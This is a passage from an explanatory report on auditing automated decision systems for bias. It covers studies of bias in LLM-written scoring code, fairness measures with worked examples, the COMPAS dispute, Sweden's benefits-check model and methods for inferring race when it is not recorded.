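With the district line removed, nobody has exactly 3 points from the other inputs, so the point for being female can no longer bring anyone to the threshold of 4. The second and third versions flag the same people, but only one of them is biased under the first definition. The remaining gap between women and men comes from "moved within a year" and does not count as bias under any of the three definitions.

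Bui and colleagues use a definition close to the first. They acknowledge that whether a trained model with race among its inputs treats people unequally depends on the data, but argue that including the attribute creates a risk and that organisations should need an explicit reason to do it. They also checked 180 pipelines by hand, in case some used the attributes to correct for bias, and found none that did. They never trained the pipelines, so the study doesn't show how many would produce unequal decisions. Some of the attributes they count, such as age in a task about insurance charges, may also have a lawful use.

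Chen and colleagues use the third definition. They run each function on real records, change one attribute and count the function as biased only if more than 10 percent of the people get a different decision. By this stricter standard, 78 percent of GPT-4o's functions for predicting income and 74 percent of those for predicting reoffending were still biased by sex. None of the income functions and 7 percent of the reoffending ones were biased by race. Unequal treatment by sex was therefore common in practice, at least in hand-written rules. The researchers acknowledge that the 10 percent limit is their own choice.

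None of these studies counts proxies for protected attributes. Bui and colleagues name postcodes as an example and leave the subject to future research. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that finding proxies requires assumptions about how inputs relate to protected attributes in a particular field, and they call their own figures conservative. Their argument is fair, since a list of column names doesn't show who lives where. But because the studies don't count proxies, a score of zero doesn't rule out large differences between groups.

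### Instructions to be fair

The easiest fix is to add a sentence to the request, and Bui and colleagues tried several such sentences. The table gives the average use of sensitive attributes across nine of the models they tested, calculated from the published results for each model.

| Added instruction | If-statements | Pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 88% |
| Avoid biased code | 58% | 90% |
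| Avoid biased code, and reason step by step | 48% | 82% |
| Do not use sensitive attributes | 47% | 66% |
| Do not use sensitive attributes, and reason step by step | 41% | 58% |

A general request to avoid bias did almost nothing. Forbidding sensitive attributes as a category helped, but left them in more than half of the pipelines. Listing the forbidden inputs by name, such as race, sex and age, worked best. Llama's use of them in pipelines fell from 89 to 4 percent, and Qwen2.5 72B's fell from 79 to 3 percent. CodeGemma 7B, a much smaller model, still used them 76 percent of the time.

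Chen and colleagues found the same with GPT-4o. When the request explained what a protected attribute is and named the one at issue, the score fell to zero in all nine combinations of task and attribute. Asking the model which inputs it would use before showing it the list was less reliable. This reduced the effect of sex on income predictions, but the share of functions predicting reoffending in which race mattered rose from 7 to 80 percent.

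Naming the attributes works only if the user already knows which ones are a problem. It protects well against bias that a model adds without being asked, but it does not stop a user who wants the bias.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Developers often tell a model to reason step by step before it writes code, because this can improve the result. The studies disagree on whether step-by-step reasoning reduces bias.

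| | Rabbi and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Four, released by early 2024 | Nine open models, some with built-in reasoning | GPT-4o |
| Tasks | 343 yes-or-no decisions | Rating applicants, students and patients | Income, credit and reoffending |
| Instruction | Reason step by step and ensure fairness | Reason step by step | Reason about which inputs are necessary and which to avoid |
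| A program is biased if | Changing an attribute changes any decision | The code gives groups different points | Changing an attribute changes over 10% of decisions |
| Result | Worse in two models | Average down from 64% to 40% | Large falls for sex, little change for age |

In the study by Rabbi and colleagues, the instruction raised GPT-3.5's score from 61 to 73 percent and codechat-bison's from 40 to 56 percent. CodeLlama's fell slightly, from 28 to 26 percent. Claude 3 Haiku's reported score stayed at about 36 percent, but all eight of its bias figures are identical to those the paper gives for the model without the instruction. This is probably a copying error, so the experiment provides evidence about only three models. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings out a model's stereotypes.

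Sun and colleagues simply told five ordinary models to think step by step, and switched reasoning on and off in four others that have it built in. The average obscures a large difference between models. In four of the nine models, bias fell from about 68 to 21 percent, but an automatic checker's rating of code quality also fell, from 0.71 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other five, quality rose slightly and bias fell only from 61 to 56 percent.

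The study's method of detecting bias could explain part of this. Its tool searches the code for lines that give one group more points than another. If it finds none, it treats the groups as equal, so a program too garbled to contain a scoring rule would pass as fair. Rabbi and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out programs that don't run. Sun and colleagues suggest instead that the models focused on fairness and wrote worse code as a result. Their figures fit both explanations, and rerunning the analysis on only the working programs would help to distinguish them.

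The wording of the instruction is less likely to explain the conflict. Bui and colleagues combined step-by-step reasoning with a general request for fairness, much as Rabbi and colleagues did, and bias fell on average. Only DeepSeek Coder 33B, one of the older models in the study by Bui and colleagues, produced if-statements that became more biased. Perhaps step-by-step reasoning led to stereotypes more often in older models, although the tasks differ too much to be sure.

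Bias also seems to depend on what the model reasons about. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to identify which inputs the task needed and which to avoid, the share of income functions affected by sex fell from 78 to 5 percent, and the share affected by marital status fell from 93 to 8 percent. The share affected by age fell only from 99 to 89 percent, perhaps because the model did not treat age as an input to avoid.

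Careful reasoning does not guarantee a fair program, so a reviewer has to check the code itself. Sun and colleagues describe a model whose reasoning for an admissions task included a reminder to be cautious about bias, but whose code then gave an extra point to applicants who were male or from a minority.

### Checking and rewriting

Language models are better at spotting sensitive attributes in code than at leaving them out. Bui and colleagues showed models finished programs and asked whether the programs used any such attributes. The models did about equally well on if-statements and pipelines, although they had put far more sensitive attributes into the pipelines. This is a good reason to check for these attributes in a separate step.

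Rabbi and colleagues built such a system from several copies of GPT-3.5, each with its own job. The first identifies the inputs the task requires, and the program may not use any others. The second writes the program. The third lists any condition that uses a forbidden input or omits a required one, and the fourth rewrites the program to fix these problems. The last two steps run up to three times.

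The strict sorting rule is sensible because wrongly excluding a useful input causes visible mistakes that somebody can fix, whereas a program that wrongly includes a person's religion may appear to work perfectly.

The share of biased programs fell from 48 percent before the first check to 28, 22 and finally 17 percent. The programs also used the right inputs more often. Nearly all the remaining bias concerned employment status, while gender and race were each below 1 percent. Rabbi and colleagues suspect that the checker accepted employment status because it is closely related to income. A checker built on the same model that wrote the programs can miss the same biases.

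Spreading responsibility for fairness across several models worked less well. In another experiment, copies of GPT-3.5 played the roles in a software team, from the analyst who defines the requirements to the tester. The team produced biased programs 24 percent of the time, far less than GPT-3.5 working alone. When the researchers told every role to consider fairness, the figure rose to 31 percent. They interpret this as each role leaving the problem to the others. Each version produced fewer than 300 working programs, so the rise could be due to chance, but the instruction clearly didn't reduce bias.

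Chen and colleagues gave their checker the code and the share of people whose decision changed when the attribute changed. After up to five rounds, sex affected 4 percent of the income functions instead of 78 percent, and age affected 47 percent instead of 99 percent. Showing the model three worked examples, with reasons for using or avoiding each input, worked better for age, which then affected 6 percent of the functions.

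Sun and colleagues correct bias earlier, in the reasoning a model produces before it writes code. They append a fixed sentence to this reasoning: "Note that this reasoning contains bias based on sensitive attributes." If the model assigns the sentence a high probability, the reasoning is probably biased, and a second model rewrites the reasoning before the first writes any code. To make this signal reliable, they train a small add-on to the model on labelled examples. Across five models, the method cut the average bias rate from 56 to 9 percent with almost no loss of quality.

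The method reduced bias much less on 32 tasks from Solar with attributes that were not used in training, such as religion and marital status. Bias fell only from 60 to 54 percent, and with 320 programs, that difference could be chance. The method also requires access to the model's internal predictions, which users of a commercial chatbot usually don't have.

None of the four studies tested whether a repaired program relied more on proxies such as postcodes.

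### Which models the figures describe

The newest model that Bui and colleagues tested was GPT-5 Mini, from 2025, and they left it out of their repair experiments. Rabbi and colleagues used models released by early 2024 and ran the checking system only on GPT-3.5. Sun and colleagues tested open models with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These studies do not cover the leading models of late 2026, so their percentages do not measure the error rate of current systems.

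Stronger models may still have the problem. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model was the most biased, but a medium-sized one was less biased than the largest. An organisation that regularly generates scoring code can measure bias in its own model, using its own settings and typical requests. Bui and colleagues and Rabbi and colleagues have both published their code.

### Reviewing a generated program

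The reviewer needs the program that will actually run, since asking for it again may produce a different one.

1. **Get the request.** Ask for the full conversation, the model's name and version, and its settings. Check whether the request required a protected attribute, offered it in a list or did not mention it. If the request required it, fixing only the code will leave the cause in place.
2. **Write down which inputs the task needs.** Do this before reading the code, with a reason for each input. Treat everything else as forbidden until somebody justifies it.
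3. **Find every input the program uses.** In a pipeline, look for the line that selects the training columns. The following line trains on everything except the label, so it includes sex or ethnicity if the table contains them, and a search for either word would find nothing:

```
inputs = past_cases.drop(columns=["fraud_found"])
```

4. **Keep audit data separate.** Store ethnicity and similar records in a different table from the training data, and join them only to test the results.
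5. **Run flip tests on real records.** Report the effect of each attribute separately. For a pipeline, train the scoring model first.
6. **Look for likely proxies, as in any other code.** A low Code Bias Score is no evidence about them.
7. **Name the forbidden inputs when asking for a correction.** "Make this fair" is too vague. Have a person or a different model check the new version against the list from step 2.
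8. **Repeat the tests after every change.** A model asked to fix one line may rewrite the whole function.

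## Comparing results between groups

Comparing results means counting how often a program flags people in each group and how often it is right about them. Unlike a flip test, this detects the effect of proxies, because it counts every flag no matter which input caused it. An auditor can do this without access to the program, using records of whom it flagged, who belongs to which group and, for most measures, who was really at fault. However, there are several measures, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same program.

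### Six measures

Suppose a benefits agency scores 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At fault and flagged | 60 | 120 |
| At fault but not flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Not at fault but flagged | 90 | 180 |
| Not at fault and not flagged | 810 | 620 |

The base rate is 10 percent in A and 20 percent in B. Four of the measures are simple divisions.

| Measure | Question | Group A | Group B | Whose outcomes the auditor needs |
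|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How often does the program flag people in this group? | 150/1,000 = 15% | 300/1,000 = 30% | Nobody's |
| False positive rate | How often does it flag people who are not at fault? | 90/900 = 10% | 180/800 = 22.5% | Everyone's, or a random sample's |
| False negative rate | How often does it miss people who are at fault? | 40/100 = 40% | 80/200 = 40% | Everyone's, or a random sample's |
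| Precision | How often is a flag right? | 60/150 = 40% | 120/300 = 40% | Only those of flagged people |

The detection rate is 100 percent minus the false negative rate, so it is 60 percent in both groups. An agency could correctly report that its flags are equally reliable for A and B and that it catches the same share of wrongdoers in each. An innocent person in B could reply, also correctly, that the program is more than twice as likely to flag them as it is to flag an innocent person in A.

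Calibration is similar to precision, but the auditor checks it at every score instead of for all flagged people together. A score is calibrated between groups if people with the same score are equally likely to be at fault, whichever group they belong to. The auditor needs the scores and the outcomes across the whole range of scores. COMPAS, the American reoffending score, fails this test for sex, since women reoffended less often than men with the same score.

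The impact ratio can be calculated without data on outcomes. It is one group's rate of favourable results divided by that of the most favoured group. Here the favourable result is not being flagged, and 70 percent of B and 85 percent of A are not flagged, so the ratio is 0.70 / 0.85 = 0.82. This passes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, even though the program flags people in B twice as often as people in A.

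The rule suits hiring, where only a few applicants get the favourable result. When the unfavourable result is the rare one, the ratio stays close to 1 even if the program treats the groups very differently. A program that flags B twice as often as A fails only if it flags more than a sixth of A. A program that flags 20 percent of B and nobody in A has a ratio of 0.8 and passes. For fraud checks and other rare penalties, an auditor should therefore also compare the share of each group flagged.

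### Why equal precision leads to unequal errors

The gap in false positive rates follows from the base rates. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The program flags N × p × detection people who are at fault. Dividing by precision gives everyone it flags, and subtracting the right flags leaves the wrong ones:

```
wrong flags = N × p × detection × (1 − precision) / precision
```

The group contains N × (1 − p) people who are not at fault. Dividing the wrong flags by that number gives the false positive rate (FPR):

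```
FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection
```

The false positive rate is 0.111 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 10 percent for A and 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 22.5 percent for B. At 40 percent precision, there are three wrong flags for every two right ones. B has twice as many people to catch, so it gets twice as many wrong flags. It also has slightly fewer innocent people, so its false positive rate is more than double A's.

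Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this relation to show that, except in two extreme cases, a score with equal precision in two groups can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates if the base rates differ. If every flag is right, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, even if the program misses many people. The equation also doesn't constrain the false positive rate of a program whose flags are all wrong.

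In the example, the agency could cut B's false positive rate to 10 percent by flagging only 80 innocent people there. If precision stayed at 40 percent, it would catch 53 of the 200 people at fault in B, a detection rate of 27 percent compared with 60 percent in A. If it still caught 120, precision in B would rise to 60 percent, so the likelihood that a flagged person was at fault would differ between the groups. Catching that many would also require a more accurate score for B, which the agency may not have.

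Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores without a threshold. They set three conditions:

- Within each group, a share z of the people with a score of z are really at fault.
- People who are not at fault have the same average score in both groups.
- People who are at fault have the same average score in both groups.

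A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of people who are not at fault and y the average score of people who are. The first condition makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

```
p = (1 − p) × x + p × y
p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y)
```

The other two conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so p must be the same too. The second line fails only if y is 1, which makes x 0 and the prediction perfect. In the example, if people at fault have an average score of 0.4 in both groups, those not at fault must average 0.07 in A and 0.15 in B.

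Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their result applies to any method of assigning risk, so an agency can't avoid the conflict by having officials estimate risk instead of a program. It has to choose among the conditions, as Amsterdam did when it decided that needless welfare investigations should fall equally on different groups.

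### The COMPAS dispute

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, May 2016) reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. It opened with two people arrested in Broward County, Florida. An 18-year-old Black woman who had briefly taken a child's bicycle received a risk score of 8 out of 10, and a 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery received a 3. Two years later the woman had no new charges, while the man was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

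Two cases are weak evidence, but ProPublica, which published the article, had also obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014. It selected the people assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations. COMPAS labels scores from 5 to 7 "medium" and higher scores "high". ProPublica counted both as flags because a guide from Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, described both as of interest to supervision agencies. The table is based on the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

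| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest) | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were far more likely to have had a low score.

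Northpointe, later renamed equivant, replied with a 37-page critique. Its main objection, according to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, was that these error rates ignored the groups' different base rates. Northpointe preferred to compare precision, which was similar for both groups. Other critics, Flores and colleagues, found that COMPAS was also calibrated by race, according to Chouldechova.

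The company also objected to counting medium scores as flags, but counting only high scores widened the gap. By that measure, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged, according to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*.

ProPublica's answer on base rates was weaker. It cited likelihood ratios (the detection rate divided by the false positive rate) of 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. According to ProPublica, this meant that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own precision figures, 59 percent for white defendants and 63 percent for Black defendants, contradict that. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag raises the odds of reoffending, and those odds were already higher for Black defendants before the flag. If two groups have equal precision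 and different base rates, their likelihood ratios have to differ, so these figures add nothing new to the disagreement.

ProPublica also fitted a regression, in which Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of similar age, sex, criminal record and later reoffending. The result shows that scores differed between people who were alike in a few recorded ways. It does not isolate the effect of race, because the regression left out the questionnaire answers that COMPAS also used.

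Chouldechova's formula explains most of the gap in false positive rates. If COMPAS had had the same precision and detection rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been 27 percent, still far below the 45 percent for Black defendants. No choice of threshold could have equalised precision and both error rates between the two groups.

That doesn't excuse the size of the gap, which also depends on how well the score predicts. If 90 percent of the people COMPAS flagged had reoffended, and it had caught the same share of each group's reoffenders as it actually did, the two groups' false positive rates would have been about 8 and 4 percent. A court could still object that the score is too inaccurate to use, because it is wrong about nearly four in ten of the people it flags.

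The formula also doesn't determine which measure should count. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one" and argues that it depends on what a score is used for. Suppose a flag adds 100 days in jail. Defendants who would not have reoffended then serve 45 extra days on average if they are Black and 23 if they are white. For them, the error rates matter much more than precision. If a flag brought help instead, the higher false positive rate would mean more help for the Black defendants in this group.

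The data was also flawed because ProPublica left out people it could not follow for two years but kept those among them who had already been rearrested. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The extra reoffenders inflated precision but hardly changed the false positive rate, which is based only on people who did not reoffend. If the reoffending rate is corrected and the other rates stay the same, precision for all defendants falls from 61 to about 52 percent.

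### Sweden's checks on parents

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, used a trained model to choose which parents to check when they claimed benefit for time off work with a sick child. The agency's supervisor, ISF, studied the model in 2018 and concluded that it did not ensure equal treatment. Lighthouse Reports began asking the agency for information in October 2021, and the agency refused for three years. ISF released its dataset, which Försäkringskassan had refused to release.

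The reporters, working with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, received the outcomes of 6,129 checks from 2017. The model had chosen 5,082 of them and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The reporters could calculate precision directly from the model's cases. To calculate false positive rates, they also needed the number of applicants without mistakes in each group, which they estimated from the random cases. For example, men made up 43.94 percent of the random sample, so the reporters assumed that men made up the same share of all 977,730 applications. They then used the share of men in the sample who had made no mistake to estimate how many men the model could have wrongly flagged.

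Each ratio in the table divides the first group's figure by the second's.

| Groups compared | Share flagged | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a degree | 3.3 | 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | 3 | 1.09 |

The impact ratio for women is above 0.99 because the model flagged only about 0.5 percent of applications. An auditor who relied on the four-fifths rule would have found no evidence of bias.

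The evidence of unfairness is strongest for women. The model flagged women more often than men, and its flags were more often wrong for women. The random checks did not show that women made more mistakes than men, so different base rates can't explain the gap. A difference in how widely risk varies within each sex might explain part of it, but testing that would require the scores, which the agency did not release.

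The measures conflict for the other three comparisons. Flags on people with a foreign background were more likely to be right, but innocent people with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged. The COMPAS dispute involved the same conflict, and higher base rates could account for part of the gap.

The reporters therefore also compared each group's share of flags with its share of the mistakes in the random sample. All four disadvantaged groups had a larger share of the flags than of the mistakes. The program in the worked example would pass this test, since B has two thirds of both the people at fault and the flags. But an accurate score can fail it when an agency checks only the very highest scores, as the French figures for lone parents show.

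#### The agency's own test

After ISF's criticism, Försäkringskassan designed its own fairness test. The agency first compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. A group fails this step if its share at least doubles or halves, or changes by more than 30 percentage points. If it fails, the agency compares the group's share of all flags with its share of correct flags, and allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. If the group fails both steps, lawyers decide whether the agency can use the model anyway.

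Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the procedure. People with a degree failed the first step because their share had halved, but every group passed the second step, so the agency could have kept the model unchanged. The limits are very loose. Men's share could fall from 44 to just over 22 percent and still pass the first step, even though the model would then select more than three women for every man. A group that received 10 percent of all flags could pass the second step even if every one of those flags was wrong.

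#### The reply and what followed

The agency had rejected ISF's findings in 2018 and questioned whether ISF's tests were accepted ways of measuring equal treatment. In 2024 it did not dispute the reporters' figures, but argued that a needless check is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator makes the final decision, and that the model was more accurate than random selection. It told Computer Weekly that applicants entitled to the benefit would receive it whether or not the model had flagged them (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*).

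That reply covers the final payment but not the investigation, which takes time and puts innocent parents under suspicion. If the reply were right, the fairness test would also have no purpose. When the reporters asked why the agency had created one if checks did no harm, it answered only that this was "appropriate".

Sweden's data-protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025 and cited the reporters' article in its letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*. The agency under inspection answered in September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY closed the case on 18 November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful. It explained in *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) that there was no longer anything to inspect. The inspected agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using the model in order to check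 it against the EU's AI Act, and that it now received absence data from employers.

Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, examined seven agencies, including Försäkringskassan. Its report *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026) found that they rarely compared results between ethnic groups, partly because they were unsure what data-protection rules allowed. The government agreed that discrimination could go undetected as a result, and asked the Equality Ombudsman to help agencies look for it. Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026) reports that IMY began examining another Swedish system in November 2026. The Public Employment Service uses it to assess what help unemployed people should get.

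### The outcome test

Comparing precision between groups is also called the outcome test. Auditors often use it on human decisions, because it requires outcomes only for the people officials selected. The reasoning is that an official who selects members of one group on weaker evidence will be wrong about that group more often.

Riksrevisionen cites a Swedish example from Brå's *Polisens arbete med profilering och likabehandling* (2023), a study of ethnic profiling by the police. When the suspect's mother was born in Africa or south-west Asia, about 30 percent of drug cases ended with a finding that no crime had occurred, compared with about 15 percent when she was born in a Nordic country. This suggests that police needed less evidence to suspect people in the first group.

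But precision is an average over everyone flagged, so it depends on how far above the threshold their risks are. In the next example, the agency knows each person's true risk, flags 200 people in each group, and uses a lower threshold for group E than for groups C and D.

| Group | Threshold | People flagged, by true risk | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 30% | 100 at 30%, 100 at 70% | 50% |
| D | 30% | 160 at 30%, 40 at 70% | 38% |
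| E | 20% | 80 at 20%, 120 at 70% | 50% |

The agency treats C and D identically, but an outcome test suggests bias against D because fewer people in D have a very high risk. The agency treats E more harshly than C, yet the test shows no bias. Chouldechova makes the same point about scores in general, noting that a perfectly calibrated score can have different precision in two groups.

Auditors can solve this by comparing people just above the threshold. In the example, that gives 30 percent for C and D and 20 percent for E, which identifies the group with the harsher rule. The study of the American health-care score similarly compared how ill Black and white patients were at the same score. This method requires the scores and enough people near the threshold. Police officers don't record a score before they stop someone, so the Swedish drug figures can't rule out that risk varies differently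 within each group, although the researchers tried to control for other explanations.

A gap in precision is more convincing when other measures support the same conclusion. For the Swedish parents, the share flagged and the false positive rate both did so only in the comparison between women and men.

### Outcomes that nobody measured fairly

Every measure except the share flagged and the impact ratio depends on knowing who was at fault. If the records contain only the wrongdoing that officials looked for, the base rates may reflect the officials' habits.

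Suppose that 200 people in group A were really at fault, as in group B, but that half of them never came to light and the program flagged none of that half. The detection rate in A is then 30 percent, not the 60 percent in the records, so people at fault in A escape detection much more often than those in B. The actual false positive rates are 11.25 percent in A and 22.5 percent in B. An auditor who relied on the records would have attributed the gap in false positive rates to a difference in base rates, when the base rates were in fact equal.

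Error rates for COMPAS are calculated from arrest records, which depend partly on where police patrol. Recalculating the rates from the same records won't correct for this. The auditor needs a source that depends less on police decisions, such as the health survey data that researchers used to estimate drug use in Oakland.

The definition of fraud also affects the base rate. The Swedish agency's case workers found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2 percent of a random sample of applications. The agency labelled an application with two or more such days as fraud, without establishing intent. Nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraud under that rule, but just over 6 percent would have with a limit of four days. Any group that makes long but honest mistakes will have a high recorded rate of fraud.

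Another difficulty is that outcomes are unknown for people nobody checked. If an agency investigates only the people its program flags, it learns what share of the flags were correct but not how many people the program missed. An auditor who treats everyone else as innocent will conclude that the program missed nobody. Court data have a similar gap, since people jailed because of a high score have little opportunity to be rearrested.

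Random checks solve this, and the Swedish audit would have been impossible without them. The checks have to include people with low scores, and investigators should not know which cases the program flagged, or they may search those more thoroughly. If an agency has never checked anyone at random, the auditor should report the precision and the share of people flagged for each group, say that the error rates are unknown, and ask for a random sample.

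### Small groups and combined traits

Random samples are often small. The Swedish sample contained about 460 men and 587 women. If around 20 percent of each group made mistakes, a true difference of up to five percentage points between men and women could easily have gone unnoticed. The finding that women made no more mistakes than men therefore rules out a large difference but not a small one.

In a more extreme case, ProPublica's regression put the odds of a medium or high score for Native American defendants at four times those of comparable white defendants. But the data contained so few Native Americans that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 18 times. Such a result is a reason to collect more data, and presenting it as a finding of either bias or fairness would be misleading. Larger groups can also be overlooked. The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe was about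 Black and white defendants, and *The Biased Algorithm* tested the same data for Hispanic defendants only in 2019.

An auditor should give a margin of error with every comparison. Lighthouse Reports calculated its margins by bootstrapping, which meant drawing 10,000 new random samples from the existing data and recalculating the gap between groups each time. If the gap often changes direction from sample to sample, it may be due to chance. With very large samples, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. According to Computer Weekly, a British government assessment of a fraud model for benefit payments found significant disparities for every characteristic it analysed, including age and nationality, but an auditor would still have to know how large each disparity was.

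Comparing groups by one trait at a time can also miss bias against people with a particular combination of traits. Suppose a program scores equal numbers of minority women, minority men, majority women and majority men.

| Share flagged | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Majority | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Everyone | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The program flags minority women three times as often as minority men, but comparing its results by sex alone or by ethnicity alone shows no gap. The auditor has to count the four combinations of sex and ethnicity separately.

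Nobody outside the agency could test combinations of traits in the Swedish model, because ISF's data came as separate tables for sex, birthplace, background, income and education, with no way to link a person across them. The agency's own test did not combine traits either. Even with linked data, the random sample would have left few people in each group, since five traits with two values each make 32 groups, with an average of 33 people in each. An auditor with so few cases should choose the most important combinations before looking at the results, because among many small groups a few will show large gaps by chance.

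## Auditing when race or gender is not recorded

To compare results between groups, an auditor needs to know who belongs to which group. Sex is usually on file, but race and ethnicity often aren't. When they're missing, the auditor has to ask people, get the information from another body such as a national statistics office, or estimate it from names and addresses.

### Why the data is missing

The law sometimes restricts collecting or using data on race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that American companies offering credit cards or car loans must show that they don't discriminate by race, but may not require applicants to state it. They can only invite voluntary answers for compliance checks. European data-protection law treats racial or ethnic origin, religion and health as special categories of data, which organisations may process only under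 an exception. Sex and age are not special categories. The Swedish agencies discussed earlier rarely compared ethnic groups, partly because of uncertainty about these rules.

An organisation may also prefer not to know which groups its score selects. The French family-benefits agency studied this, and its opponents used the study against it in court. Without data on ethnicity, an agency can't produce such evidence about ethnic groups.

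| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people | Uses people's own description of themselves | People who answer may differ from those who don't, and past cases are hard to cover |
| Link to another body's records | Covers past cases | Needs permission, and some records don't match |
| Infer from name and address | Needs only data the organisation already holds | Wrong about many individuals, and can distort the gap between groups |

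### Inferring race from a surname and an address

The best-known method of inference in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses census data on the races of people with each surname and on where members of each race live:

```
P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(area | race)
```

Suppose people with a certain surname are equally likely to belong to group A or group B. Nationwide, 6 in 10,000 members of A live in a particular area, compared with 2 in 10,000 members of B. Multiplying each group's surname probability by the share of its members who live in the area gives 0.5 × 0.0006 = 0.0003 for A and 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001 for B. Dividing each result by their sum, 0.0004, gives a 75 percent chance that a person with this surname in this area belongs to A and a 25 percent chance that they belong to B.

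An auditor can easily use the wrong figure for the area. If A has 1 million members and B has 9 million, then 600 people from A and 1,800 from B live in the area, so A makes up 25 percent of residents. An auditor who multiplied by that share would get a 25 percent chance of A instead of 75 percent. This counts the sizes of the groups twice, because the surname figure already reflects them.

BISG assumes that, within each race, surnames are unrelated to where people live, which often isn't quite true. If minority members who have distinctive surnames are more likely than other members to live in minority areas, surname and address provide overlapping information, and the method's probabilities will be too close to 0 or 1.

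### The likeliest group or weights

An auditor can assign each person to their most likely group, so that someone with a 75 percent chance of belonging to group A counts as a member of A. Alternatively, the auditor can use the probabilities as weights, so that the same person counts as 0.75 of a person in A and 0.25 of a person in group B.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues illustrate the problem using a lender that serves two neighbourhoods. In the rich one, 70 applicants belong to group A and 30 to group B. In the poor one, 30 belong to A and 70 to B. The auditor knows where each applicant lives but not which group they belong to. The first two lending rules in the table are theirs, and the third reverses the second. Gaps are in percentage points.

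| Approved in the rich area | Approved in the poor area | True gap | Gap using the likeliest group | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 100%, B 100% | A 0%, B 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| A 70%, B 80% | A 20%, B 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| A 80%, B 70% | A 30%, B 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Assigning each person to the most likely group exaggerates the gap in all three cases, because the auditor counts members of B in the rich area, who usually get loans, as members of A. Weights give the right answer for the first rule, because that lender looks only at the neighbourhood. Under the third rule, the lender treats members of B worse than their neighbours in A. Weights understate this discrimination, the kind an auditor most needs to find, because everyone in a neighbourhood has the same weights.

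The researchers also tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which applicants' race was known. They inferred race from location alone. Assigning each person to the likeliest group overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting people by their probability of belonging to each group understated them. Classifying only people with at least a 90 percent probability of belonging to one group increased the overstatement and left out 63 percent of applicants. These errors can have legal consequences. The US consumer-finance regulator used BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine for a car lender, and critics objected partly because the method appeared to exaggerate disparities.

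### When the score also uses neighbourhood

Errors in inferred race distort an audit most when they vary between neighbourhoods and the score also uses neighbourhood. Suppose a program flags everyone in North and nobody in South, two neighbourhoods with 1,000 residents each. The last census found that 60 percent of people in North belonged to a minority, but the share has since fallen to 40 percent. The share in South is still 20 percent.

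The program really flags 67 percent of the minority and 43 percent of the majority. An auditor who used the old census shares as weights would estimate 75 and 33 percent, overstating the gap as 42 percentage points rather than 24. If the program had flagged half the people in each district at random, the auditor would have found 50 percent for both groups, however outdated the census was.

The auditor should check the inferred races in each district against a sample of people whose race is known. Average national accuracy could hide a large error in the district with most of the flags.

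### Tax audits in the United States

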